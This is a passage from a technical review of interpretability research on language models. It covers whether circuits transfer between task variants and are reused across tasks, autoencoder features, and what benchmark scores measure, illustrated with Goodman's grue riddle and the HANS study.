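| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks were nearly useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit worked on both. About 28% of its connections were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. So the search seems to have combined two mechanisms, and the faithfulness score didn't show this. The researchers' main method gave the same result for all ten combinations of model and tasks they tried. A cruder method produced two exceptions out of nine, including a mixed circuit that worked on addition but hardly at all on entity binding.

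The same could happen with prompts that researchers consider a single task. Rai and colleagues therefore argue that circuits should be specific to a mechanism instead of a task. They propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one before searching for circuits. This method largely separated the two versions in each of the seven pairs that failed both ways, though the researchers had set the number of groups. For the other pairs, circuits from the sorted groups weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

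### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the structure of the prompts fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the right answer is the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They matched the bands for word length and used only lower-case words.

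The experiments used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and three datasets for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. The search method tries removing each connection in turn and leaves it out if the output changes by less than a set threshold.

At first, the circuits looked specialized. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were bigger. Two circuits for the same band also overlapped slightly more than two circuits for different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands.

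To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers started with a core of connections that appeared in all five conditions. Using only this core, the largest model got 12% of the answers right. When they added connections from one band's circuit, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on that band's words and by 73 points on other words. The ratio of the second gain to the first, which they call transfer efficiency, was 0.97. It would have been near zero if the added connections had helped only on that band's words. The lowest transfer efficiency was 0.81, for the smallest model, which often failed at the task anyway.

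A looser core, made of the connections found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeated searches on the same band also gave very different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band, but each circuit worked about as well on the other two datasets as on its own.

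Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". They suggest that the model has several routes that could perform the same computation. A search that removes connections one at a time has to leave some route in place, and small differences in the data determine which one remains.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model, remained for each circuit's own band. It disappeared when the researchers set the ablated values to zero, and was no longer statistically significant when they used averages instead. The zeroing result is weak evidence because the three largest models then got almost no answers right, which left little to compare. A smaller experiment on choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun also found broad transfer, with efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99.

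### Edge-level and source-level tests

The results depended heavily on what the researchers ablated. Suppose head A sends information to heads B, C and D, and the search keeps only the connection from A to B. An edge-level test preserves that connection and replaces what A sends to C and D with values from a contrasting prompt. A source-level test preserves all three connections, because A is the source of at least one connection in the circuit.

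Source-level tests therefore include connections that the search rejected. In the largest model, the strict core got 12% of answers right in the edge-level test and 97% in the source-level test. A researcher who ran only the source-level test would have concluded that the strict core was almost the whole mechanism and missed that it needs one of several interchangeable sets of extra connections. Many earlier studies tested circuits at the source level, so some published circuits may be less complete than they seem.

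### A check on two known mechanisms

To check whether the test always finds broad transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case in which transfer should fail. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that consist of one of two cue words, six random words, and a repeat of one of those six. With the first cue, the right answer is the word that followed the repeated word earlier in the prompt. With the second, it is the repeated word's partner in a fixed table, which the network must memorize during training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

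Seven networks learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules relied on different parts of the network. In one network, ablating the attention heads after the first layer reduced accuracy on the copying rule from 100% to 0% and left accuracy on the memorized rule at 100%. Ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers reduced accuracy on the memorized rule to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six of the seven networks passed this check.

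The circuit tests then gave clear results in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Circuits of those sizes would overlap by 0.14 by chance. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −0.06, so connections from one rule's circuit didn't help with the other rule.

This makes it unlikely that the frequency bands use mechanisms as different as these. But one rule relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks, which is about as sharp a difference as a transformer allows. The check therefore doesn't show that the tests would detect two mechanisms that share most of their parts in an ordinary language model.

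### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies agree on the task they share. Sequence completion is also a form of copying, and all nine of Rai and colleagues' sequence completion pairs transferred in both directions, in three models outside the Pythia family. The disagreement comes from the other tasks and from different ways of counting mechanisms.

| | Rai and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
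|---|---|---|
| What changed between prompts | Number of items, order, position, wording or kind of word | How common the words were |
| Circuit size | Always 5% of connections | Whatever remained after removing connections with small effects |
| Score | Logit difference between right and wrong answers | Whether the most likely word was the right one |
| Sign of separate mechanisms | Each circuit falls short on the other version | A circuit's connections help its own condition much more than others |

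A model doesn't obviously need different steps to copy a rare word than to copy a common one. It could well need different steps to find the last of eight boxes than to find the first, especially if it keeps track of the order of a list. Both studies could be right about the prompts they tested.

The choice of criterion explains more of the difference. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for the two rarer bands got 92% of answers right on the two more common bands, but circuits for the more common bands got only 72% right on the rarer ones. By Rai and colleagues' standard, some of these pairs would probably count as one-way transfers. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead attribute the imbalance to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. The imbalance mostly reversed in their experiment on "is" and "are", where the circuits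 for rarer nouns weren't consistently larger. Size can't explain the one-way transfers between versions of IOI or entity binding, because within each model, all of those circuits had the same number of connections.

If only failures in both directions count as good evidence of separate mechanisms, Rai and colleagues found such evidence in seven of their pairs (5%). Even in those pairs, the transferred circuits recovered between 39% and 96% of the model's performance, whereas the cue-word networks gained nothing from connections from the wrong rule's circuit. The scores aren't directly comparable, but the seven pairs look more like mechanisms that share many parts than like unrelated ones.

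Overlap between circuits is a poor way to tell different wiring from different computation. Rai and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the prompts for the same version. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction overlapped by only 0.30 to 0.48, but the larger Pythia models had similar overlaps between circuits that did the same job. Transfer is a better test because it shows whether the differences affect the answers.

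A circuit found on varied prompts may work on all of them because it contains several mechanisms, as the mixed circuits did, and not because the prompts share one. Bayat Makou and colleagues also kept or removed each connection at every word position at once, so they could have missed two mechanisms that use the same connection at different positions. This limitation would matter a great deal for entity binding, where position is what changed.

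They also tried a more direct test, replacing all the internal values at the last position with those from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output changed to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. This is limited evidence of a shared computation, because in three of the five models the swap worked best at the last layer. By then the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so replacing everything at that position would carry the answer across however the model had computed it. Swapping one intermediate variable, as in tests for causal abstraction, would be stronger evidence.

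### One head with different inputs

A model can also use the same heads in different ways on two prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt by working out why each head attends where it does.

A head's attention score for a pair of positions depends on the values at both. With d as the position that attends and s as the position it attends to, the score before normalization is

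Σ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

where x_d and x_s are the lists of values at the two positions, and uₖ, vₖ and σₖ come from the head's parameters. Each term in the sum is like a channel that is strong when the two positions contain matching information. Franco and colleagues divide x_d and x_s into the contributions of earlier components, so that they can measure what each component sends through each channel. They then subtract the most important contributions one at a time until the head would no longer attend to that position. The contributions they had to subtract are the "signals" in the circuit, and the tracing continues backwards from the components that sent them.

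The experiment used 15 sentence templates, each with the names in both orders. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, which corresponded to the wording of the templates.

Name Mover head 9.9 was active for both orders in GPT-2 small but received very different signals. When the recipient came second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", four earlier heads marked "Mary" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, the signals had vaguer labels about parallel or repeated structure. A language model wrote these labels, and a statistical test found that 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had labels that fit better than chance. Franco and colleagues describe the interpretations as suggestive. Their method doesn't trace what caused an MLP block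 to send a signal.

They found a similar pattern in mGPT, a multilingual model. It reused components across the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of IOI, but many of the signals were specific to one language. The circuits clustered first by name order, then by language within each order.

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit for one name order works on the other. Rai and colleagues did, with a different search method, in GPT-2 small. On sentences where the recipient comes first, the circuit for the opposite order had a faithfulness of 0.55, close to the 0.59 of the circuit found for those sentences. On sentences where the recipient comes second, the circuit for the opposite order scored 0.52, far below the 0.85 of the circuit found for those sentences. Since neither circuit was useless on the other order, the results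 fit two mechanisms that share some parts, but not a claim that name order makes no difference or that GPT-2 small has two separate IOI mechanisms.

### Different heads in different models

Differences between models are larger. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested IOI in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token. Xu looked for four kinds of head from the original IOI circuit according to where they attend, then replaced their outputs with averages. The last four rows give the change in how often the model's most likely next word was the right name, in percentage points:

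| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name ranked above the wrong one | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Right name is the most likely word | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous Token heads ablated | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads ablated | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name Mover heads ablated | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-Inhibition heads ablated | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models choose almost perfectly between the two names, but each depends most on a different kind of head. The scoring rule matters again, because OLMoE often gave another word, such as a function word, a higher logit than either name. Ablating OLMoE's S-Inhibition heads hardly changed how often the right name came first, but it reduced the average logit difference between the names from 3.95 to 0.95.

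Xu compared these effects with those of ablating random heads in the same layers. For OLMoE's Name Movers, ablating a random group of heads instead reduced accuracy by 0.5 points on average across ten groups, so the effect of ablating the Name Movers was fairly specific to those heads. For OLMo's Name Movers, ablating random groups reduced accuracy by 9.6 points, more than half of the Name Movers' effect in the table.

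A small or positive effect of ablation on accuracy doesn't prove that a kind of head plays no part. In GPT-2 small, backup heads compensated almost completely when Wang and colleagues removed the Name Movers. Something similar may happen in Pythia 1B, where ablating the Name Movers alone slightly improved accuracy. Ablating them together with the S-Inhibition heads reduced accuracy by 53 points and made the model score the wrong name higher on average.

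The exact figures also warrant caution. Xu reports that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on similar sentences. The names or some other part of Xu's set-up may have been unsuitable for GPT-2.

Still, the broad pattern is hard to explain if a task is defined by its mechanism. Xu could compare the three models only because the method of marking their answers didn't depend on which heads they used. Sun and Toneva's measure of equivalent explanations had separated GPT-2 from Pythia on IOI, and that comparison also required giving both families the same prompts.

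### Whether researchers should redraw the task

Philosophers of science have long accepted that learning about a mechanism can change what scientists think they are explaining. Scientists usually describe a phenomenon before they look for the parts responsible, but they often revise the description after seeing what they find. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson called this "reconstituting" the phenomenon in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* describes as the earliest clear statement of the modern mechanistic approach.

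After brain surgery, the patient known as H.M. could hardly form new memories of events, but he still improved with practice at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. This gave psychologists reason to stop treating memory as one ability with one mechanism. Scientists can also merge phenomena that looked different but turn out to have the same cause.

The proposal to look for mechanism-specific circuits applies this idea to language models. If a model uses different mechanisms to find the first box and the last box, "entity binding" may be a poor description of any one thing it does, just as "memory" was. There is no reason to describe copying common words and copying rare words as two abilities if both go through the same steps.

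The reply is that such changes revise the description of behaviour but not the norm. Dividing the inputs into two groups doesn't change S(x), the set of correct outputs, for any input x. If the pen is in the last box, the correct answer to a question about that box is "pen", whether researchers call the task "entity binding" or "finding the last item". Merging two tasks also leaves the correct answers unchanged, as long as no input has different correct answers in the two tasks. Rai and colleagues propose using the mechanism to choose which examples a circuit should explain, which doesn't require using it to determine which answers are correct.

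Replacing a task's specification with a description of the mechanism would change which answers count as correct. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses IOI prompts in which John gives Mary a drink, with extra sentences about Mary so that her name occurs three times and John's twice. The published algorithm suppresses the most repeated name, so it should output "John", although the indirect object is still Mary. If researchers redefined the task as "drop the most repeated name", "John" would become the correct answer, and a model that answered "Mary" because it understood the sentence would be wrong. Researchers could adopt that rule if it were useful, but finding it inside GPT-2 wouldn't oblige them to.

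Bechtel and Richardson's idea is more persuasive when the task description is a theory. The claim that GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects could be a bad description of what the model does, and the results on name order and passive sentences count against the simplest version of that claim. Researchers can correct the theory and still score the model's answers by the original rule.

Even as descriptions of behaviour, circuits may not offer clear places to divide a task. In Qwen, circuits found on the first, third, seventh and eighth boxes had faithfulness scores of 0.27, 0.39, 0.82 and 0.93 on prompts about the eighth box, which looks more like a gradual change than a switch between two mechanisms. Mutual transfer doesn't have to sort versions of a task into groups either. Circuits could transfer between versions 1 and 2 and between versions 2 and 3, but not between versions 1 and 3,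 and then there would be no correct place to divide them. Dividing tasks by the connections in their circuits would also mean dividing the copying task again after almost every circuit search.

A difference between mechanisms can still give researchers a reason to test groups of prompts separately, because a model may do well on one group and badly on another. Sometimes behaviour alone shows this. Rai and colleagues found that GPT-2 small got about 99% of ordinary IOI prompts right but only 61% of prompts with three names. A single average would hide that difference, and reporting the two scores separately wouldn't change the correct answer to any prompt.

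## Experiments on whether one circuit serves one task

One mechanism can perform several tasks. For example, the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit contains attention heads that detect a repeated word and heads that copy a word to the output, and both would be useful for much more than finding indirect objects.

### Heads shared by two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a colour-naming task in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. Each colour-naming prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

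In both tasks, the model has to notice a repeated word and use it to decide which earlier word to copy. The researchers took the most important 2% of heads for each task, which gave 32 different heads, 25 of them important for both tasks. The tasks differed mainly in how the model used the repetition. In IOI, S-Inhibition heads turn the copying heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, three other heads direct the copying heads towards the right colour.

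The S-Inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours and made the model slightly worse at the task. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. When the researchers forced three S-Inhibition heads and a Negative Name Mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

To do this, the researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so the higher accuracy is weak evidence about what the model could do alone. The effect on the copying heads is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours after the researchers changed the S-Inhibition heads, as they would in IOI, which suggests that both tasks can use the same mechanism for choosing between options.

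### Reuse, necessity and specificity

Two tasks might share a head because they have a step in common, or because the model needs that head for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tried to distinguish these cases. They tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

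For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers estimated how much every part of the model affected the answer and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They did this twice, first with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts and then with single MLP neurons. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, and at least 229,000 neurons.

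Suppose a task has four prompts, whose circuits are ABC, ABD, ABE and ACF. The task's circuit is then ABC. Suppose also that the model normally gets 90% of answers right. Removing A, B and C lowers its accuracy to 30%. Removing three random parts from outside the circuit lowers it to 75%, and removing another task's circuit lowers it to 35% on average.

| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
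| Reuse | Average share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | (3/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 4 = 75% |
| Necessity | Extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of random parts, as a share of normal accuracy | (75 − 30) / 90 = 0.5 |
| Specificity gap | Accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit, minus the average loss from removing other tasks' circuits | (90 − 30) − (90 − 35) = 5 points |

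This circuit is consistent and necessary but hardly specific, because removing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage.

### Results for components and neurons

Li and Subramani used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate how much each part of the model matters to its answer. Both methods take the change in a part's value between a prompt and its contrasting prompt, then multiply it by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that part. They differ in how they calculate the sensitivity.

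| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The same heads and blocks recurred across prompts, but for circuits found with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as removing the task's own. Few neurons recurred across prompts, but removing a task's own neurons hurt performance far more than removing another task's. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

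In the two Gemma models, the lack of specificity is partly a result of the circuit's size. These models have 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG chose MLP blocks for nearly all of the 24 components allowed in a circuit. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, an overlap of at least 0.85. The Gemma circuits for logical expressions and IOI were identical. Too few blocks are also left over to choose a random control with the same mix of heads and blocks, so the necessity scores for these circuits may be too high.

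This doesn't explain the overlap in the other models. In the Llama and Qwen models, most of the circuit's components were heads, and two tasks' circuits still overlapped by 0.45 to 0.49 on average. Random circuits of the same size would overlap by about 0.05.

Addition was a partial exception. The researchers split each pair of circuits into shared and unshared components, this time keeping only components that appeared for every prompt. When they removed the components found only in the addition circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing the unshared components hurt accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

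The two methods also selected largely different components for the same task. Their circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The components in these circuits therefore probably depended more on the method than on the task.

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of shared circuits, including Merullo and colleagues' study, didn't rule out the possibility that the shared parts are necessary for every task. The criticism is fair, but Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads. They also note that the published greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The heads shared by IOI and colour naming may therefore be less general than the MLP blocks that dominate many of the EAP-IG circuits.

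### Which tasks share parts

Neurons may be specific to a family of tasks instead of a single one. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. On average, these neurons overlapped by 12.9% between tasks in the same group and 3.0% between tasks in different groups. Replacing the activations of one task's neurons with activations from contrasting prompts reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its group and by 2.5% on tasks outside it.

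Tasks in the same group also tend to use similar words, which could explain some of the sharing. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, varied the words and the task separately. A model had to calculate "2 * 1 + 3", calculate the same expression written in words, or spell out the expression without calculating it. The two calculation circuits were relatively similar, but the circuits for calculating and spelling out the same expression were not, so the task affected the circuit more than the wording did.

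The size limit caused a problem here too. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found for spelling out expressions could also calculate fairly well. The researchers think spelling needed fewer connections than the fixed size allowed, so the circuit included extra ones that served other tasks. This sharing decreased when they kept only as many connections as each task needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.85.

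Tasks can also share components because their answers take the same form. With RelP, the component-level circuits for the three multiple-choice tasks overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86, perhaps because all three require the model to choose a letter. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges that the heads shared by two yes-or-no tasks might weigh the evidence or might only help to output "yes" or "no".

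Low overlap between two tasks' circuits doesn't show that the tasks are independent. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for different grammar and vocabulary tasks had little in common, yet they performed one another's tasks better than they performed reasoning or factual tasks. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few shared connections may account for much of the circuits' performance, in which case counting all connections equally would hide the importance of those few.

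### Success in another format

The overlap between the circuits a model uses for different formats of a problem can help to predict whether it will get the answer right. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same sums written in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. It compared the neurons that mattered most for each language with those that mattered most for numerals.

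| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | 1 |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Models with more overlap also did better in English and Spanish, but the trend for Italian wasn't statistically significant. When a model hardly used its numeral circuit for a sum in words, it nearly always got the answer wrong. Using that circuit made a right answer more likely but didn't guarantee one. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that a small core of neurons is used for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems, while less important neurons are more specific to one format.

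The shared neurons help explain why a model gets a sum right in one format and wrong in another. De Varda and colleagues caution that they can identify shared neurons but not what those neurons compute.

### Combining circuits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a small transformer on ten operations on strings of symbols, tasks whose relations are known exactly, and looked for the neurons necessary for each one. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and moving its first symbol to the end were among the most similar, with overlaps of 0.36 to 0.42. Most pairs of operations had overlaps of 0.20 to 0.30.

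These three circuits still couldn't reliably perform one another's tasks. The reversing circuit swapped the ends correctly 1% of the time, and the swapping circuit reversed strings correctly 27% of the time.

The score used to measure sharing can also exaggerate it. Copying "A B C D" and swapping its first and last symbols both leave "B C" in the middle. On a scale where 1 means that a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, the copying circuit scored 0.64 on the swapping task, but only 0.01 at the positions where the two tasks have different correct answers. Most of its apparent success came from the similarity between the two specifications.

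The researchers then joined circuits by keeping every neuron that was in either one. This is how often each circuit gave exactly the right output:

| Operation | Correct output for A B C D | Repeating circuit | Reversing circuit | Both circuits joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Echo the last symbol | A B C D D | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D | 86% | 0% | 69% |
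| Reverse | D C B A | 12% | 96% | 10% |
| Swap the ends | D B C A | 21% | 1% | 4% |

The joined circuit could echo the last symbol, which neither of its parts could do alone. However, it could not reverse strings, even though it contained the whole reversing circuit. The researchers had set the remaining neurons to their average values on repeating tasks, so either these averages or the added neurons could have interfered. Under either explanation, the same neurons stopped reversing strings because the values of other neurons had changed.

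### General machinery

A computer's processor uses the same adder to total an invoice and to work out where the next item is stored in memory. Removing the adder would break both calculations. An engineer can specify the adder without mentioning either calculation, since its correct output is the sum of its inputs. But to explain how the computer produces the invoice, the engineer also needs to know which numbers reach the adder and where the result goes.

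Some parts of language models may serve several tasks. Li and Subramani found 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B that were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which they think may do general work such as storing knowledge. The other three were attention heads. One of these heads gave 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the words "true" and "false" in logical expressions, and 47% to the names in IOI. This head seems to attend to whatever words the task depends on, though someone who studied only IOI could reasonably describe it as attending to names.

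A shared component's role in a task depends on its inputs and on the parts that use its output. Those inputs can vary even within one task. Franco and colleagues found that a single Name Mover head received different signals for different name orders.

When two tasks share a circuit, researchers can infer less from the circuit about either task. The correct answer to a logical expression is "true" or "false", and the correct answer in indirect object identification is a name, yet the two tasks had the same circuit in the Gemma models. Nobody could recover either task's specification from that list of components. The tasks do use different neurons, so someone could try to define each task by its neurons instead of by heads and blocks. But few of the same neurons recur across prompts, so the neurons that appear in most prompts' circuits leave out nearly all of what matters for any one prompt.

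### Defining a circuit without its task

A list of heads can be written down without naming a task, but calling it "the circuit for IOI" means that it passed a test on IOI. Researchers can still find a circuit without using correct answers. de Varda and colleagues ran each model on paired prompts such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =" and recorded whatever it answered. They then looked for the neurons that made it favor its answer to the first prompt over its answer to the second. If they had used the correct answers, they would have found neurons that could help produce those answers but that the model doesn't necessarily rely on when it makes mistakes.

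Researchers can identify a circuit for what a model does with certain prompts without specifying what it should do, but they still have to choose the prompts and the contrast. Correct answers also mattered for prediction, since circuits found on sums that the models couldn't solve didn't predict success in other formats.

### Decompositions that start without a task

Other methods divide up a network before anyone names a task. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal values from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Training it means reducing a quantity such as

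‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where x is the list of internal values at one position, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and λ sets how strongly to favour using fewer features. This formula doesn't refer to a task, a prompt's correct answer or even the model's output. The person training the autoencoder does choose the texts, the number of features and λ.

Li and Subramani repeated their tests using features in place of neurons. The 425,984 features came from published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. The features were about as specific to a task as neurons, with a gap of 28.3% of normal accuracy compared with 29.7%. Average reuse was higher for features, at 17.3% compared with 9.4%, but most of the difference came from addition. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits. The autoencoders missed between 6% and 53% of the variation, depending on the layer.

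Removing all 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own most important features instead reduced the correct name's probability by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, IOI prompts are examples of the same task because they share a relation between words, such as which name occurs only once, and the model need not represent that relation with the same feature in every prompt.

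The number of features also depends partly on the researcher's choices, because a larger autoencoder may split one feature into several. Many researchers see this splitting as a failure to find the model's true features. Williams and colleagues question whether a single true set exists, since biologists study cells, organs and organisms without treating any one level as the correct one.

Researchers then have to work out what each feature represents. Suppose a feature is active on "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. It might represent a woman's name, a name that occurs once, or the indirect object. Researchers can test these labels on sentences where they differ, such as one in which the indirect object is a man or occurs twice. They can do this without defining a correct answer for the model, because each label is a hypothesis about when the feature is active. But they would only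 think to test "indirect object" if they already had that grammatical concept, and they need a way to identify the indirect object in each new sentence.

Researchers need a task specification to say that a feature is wrong. A label that lists the feature's exceptions would never be wrong, such as "every carry except the one in 19 + 19" for the unit that missed only that carry. The reason to prefer a simpler label, such as "carry", comes from what the network is supposed to do.

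## Audits of what benchmark scores measure

A model that answers every question on a test correctly could be described as having any of several abilities, just as a feature that is active on "Mary" fits several labels. The benchmark's name doesn't determine which ability the score is evidence of, so someone has to decide.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the general problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose that every emerald people have examined before a certain time is green. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to a thing if someone examines it before that time and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then both green and grue. But if all emeralds are green, the next one will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, the next one will be blue. The evidence fits both claims equally well, yet nobody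 expects a blue emerald. Goodman's riddle is to explain why "green" is suitable for such predictions and "grue" isn't. (Quus has the same structure as grue.)

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the riddle to AI. A high score on legal questions could be evidence of general legal reasoning, an ability to answer questions about a supplied text, or an ability to recognize patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions may predict the same result on every scored item but different results when a lawyer wants a memo that requires finding and comparing current sources. More questions written to the same rules might not help choose between them.

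Reynolds calls an inference from observed cases to new ones "projectible" if there is enough reason to make it. Such reasons could include tests on the new kind of case, deliberate changes to features that might matter, background knowledge, and repetition with other models or at other sites. A benchmark can't be projectible in general, because a score may support predictions about further questions from the same template but hardly any about professional work.

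Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning people have used it successfully in many past predictions. This answer is less helpful for AI because words such as "reasoning" have a long record in predictions about people but a short one in predictions about models.

### Two rules that fit ten items

Consider a short test of whether one sentence implies another:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Answer |
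|---|---|---|
| The doctor and the lawyer slept. | The lawyer slept. | Yes |
| The tired actor left. | The actor left. | Yes |
| The judge sang loudly. | The judge sang. | Yes |
| The banker met the author on Monday. | The banker met the author. | Yes |
| The artist danced and sang. | The artist danced. | Yes |
| The doctor slept. | The doctor ran. | No |
| The actor left. | The judge left. | No |
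| The judge sang. | The judge sang loudly. | No |
| The banker met the author. | The banker met the artist. | No |
| The artist danced. | The artist and the doctor danced. | No |

A model would score 100% if it answered "yes" exactly when the first sentence implies the second, or if it answered "yes" exactly when every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. These are different task specifications. For an eleventh item, "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", the correct answer is "no" under the first specification and "yes" under the second.

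If a test writer makes every "yes" item by dropping a detail and every "no" item by adding a new word, both rules would answer a thousand such items correctly. The longer test would therefore not change the odds between them.

### Equal scores and different competence

Trained models do learn rules like the second one. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier added on top and in the order of the training examples. On new items of the same kind as the training data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of these items.

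The researchers then used HANS, a diagnostic set that includes items where shortcuts such as word overlap give the wrong answer. On items that swap subject and object, like the doctor and the lawyer above, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so a copy that scored 0% consistently answered "yes", as the overlap rule does. Even the best copy was far from following the first rule. The copies differed much less on the other main categories of HANS, so the ordinary test had missed a specific difference rather than a general lack of ability.

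The networks' parameters show a similar division. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that did relatively well on overlap items are in a separate basin (a region of parameter values where the training loss is low) from the copies that failed. Someone who knew only the basins could sort the copies into two groups, but would need test sentences or a closer study of the networks to find out which group used grammar.

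In a newer case, changing the test items reversed a ranking. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, audited AeroIntent, a benchmark of simulated drone videos in which a classifier must judge what the drone is doing, such as scouting or escaping. The audit's 176 videos show 22 flight programs, each repeated with eight drone configurations. One classifier received only the position and size of the box around the drone in each frame, and another received features from ResNet-18, an image-recognition network.

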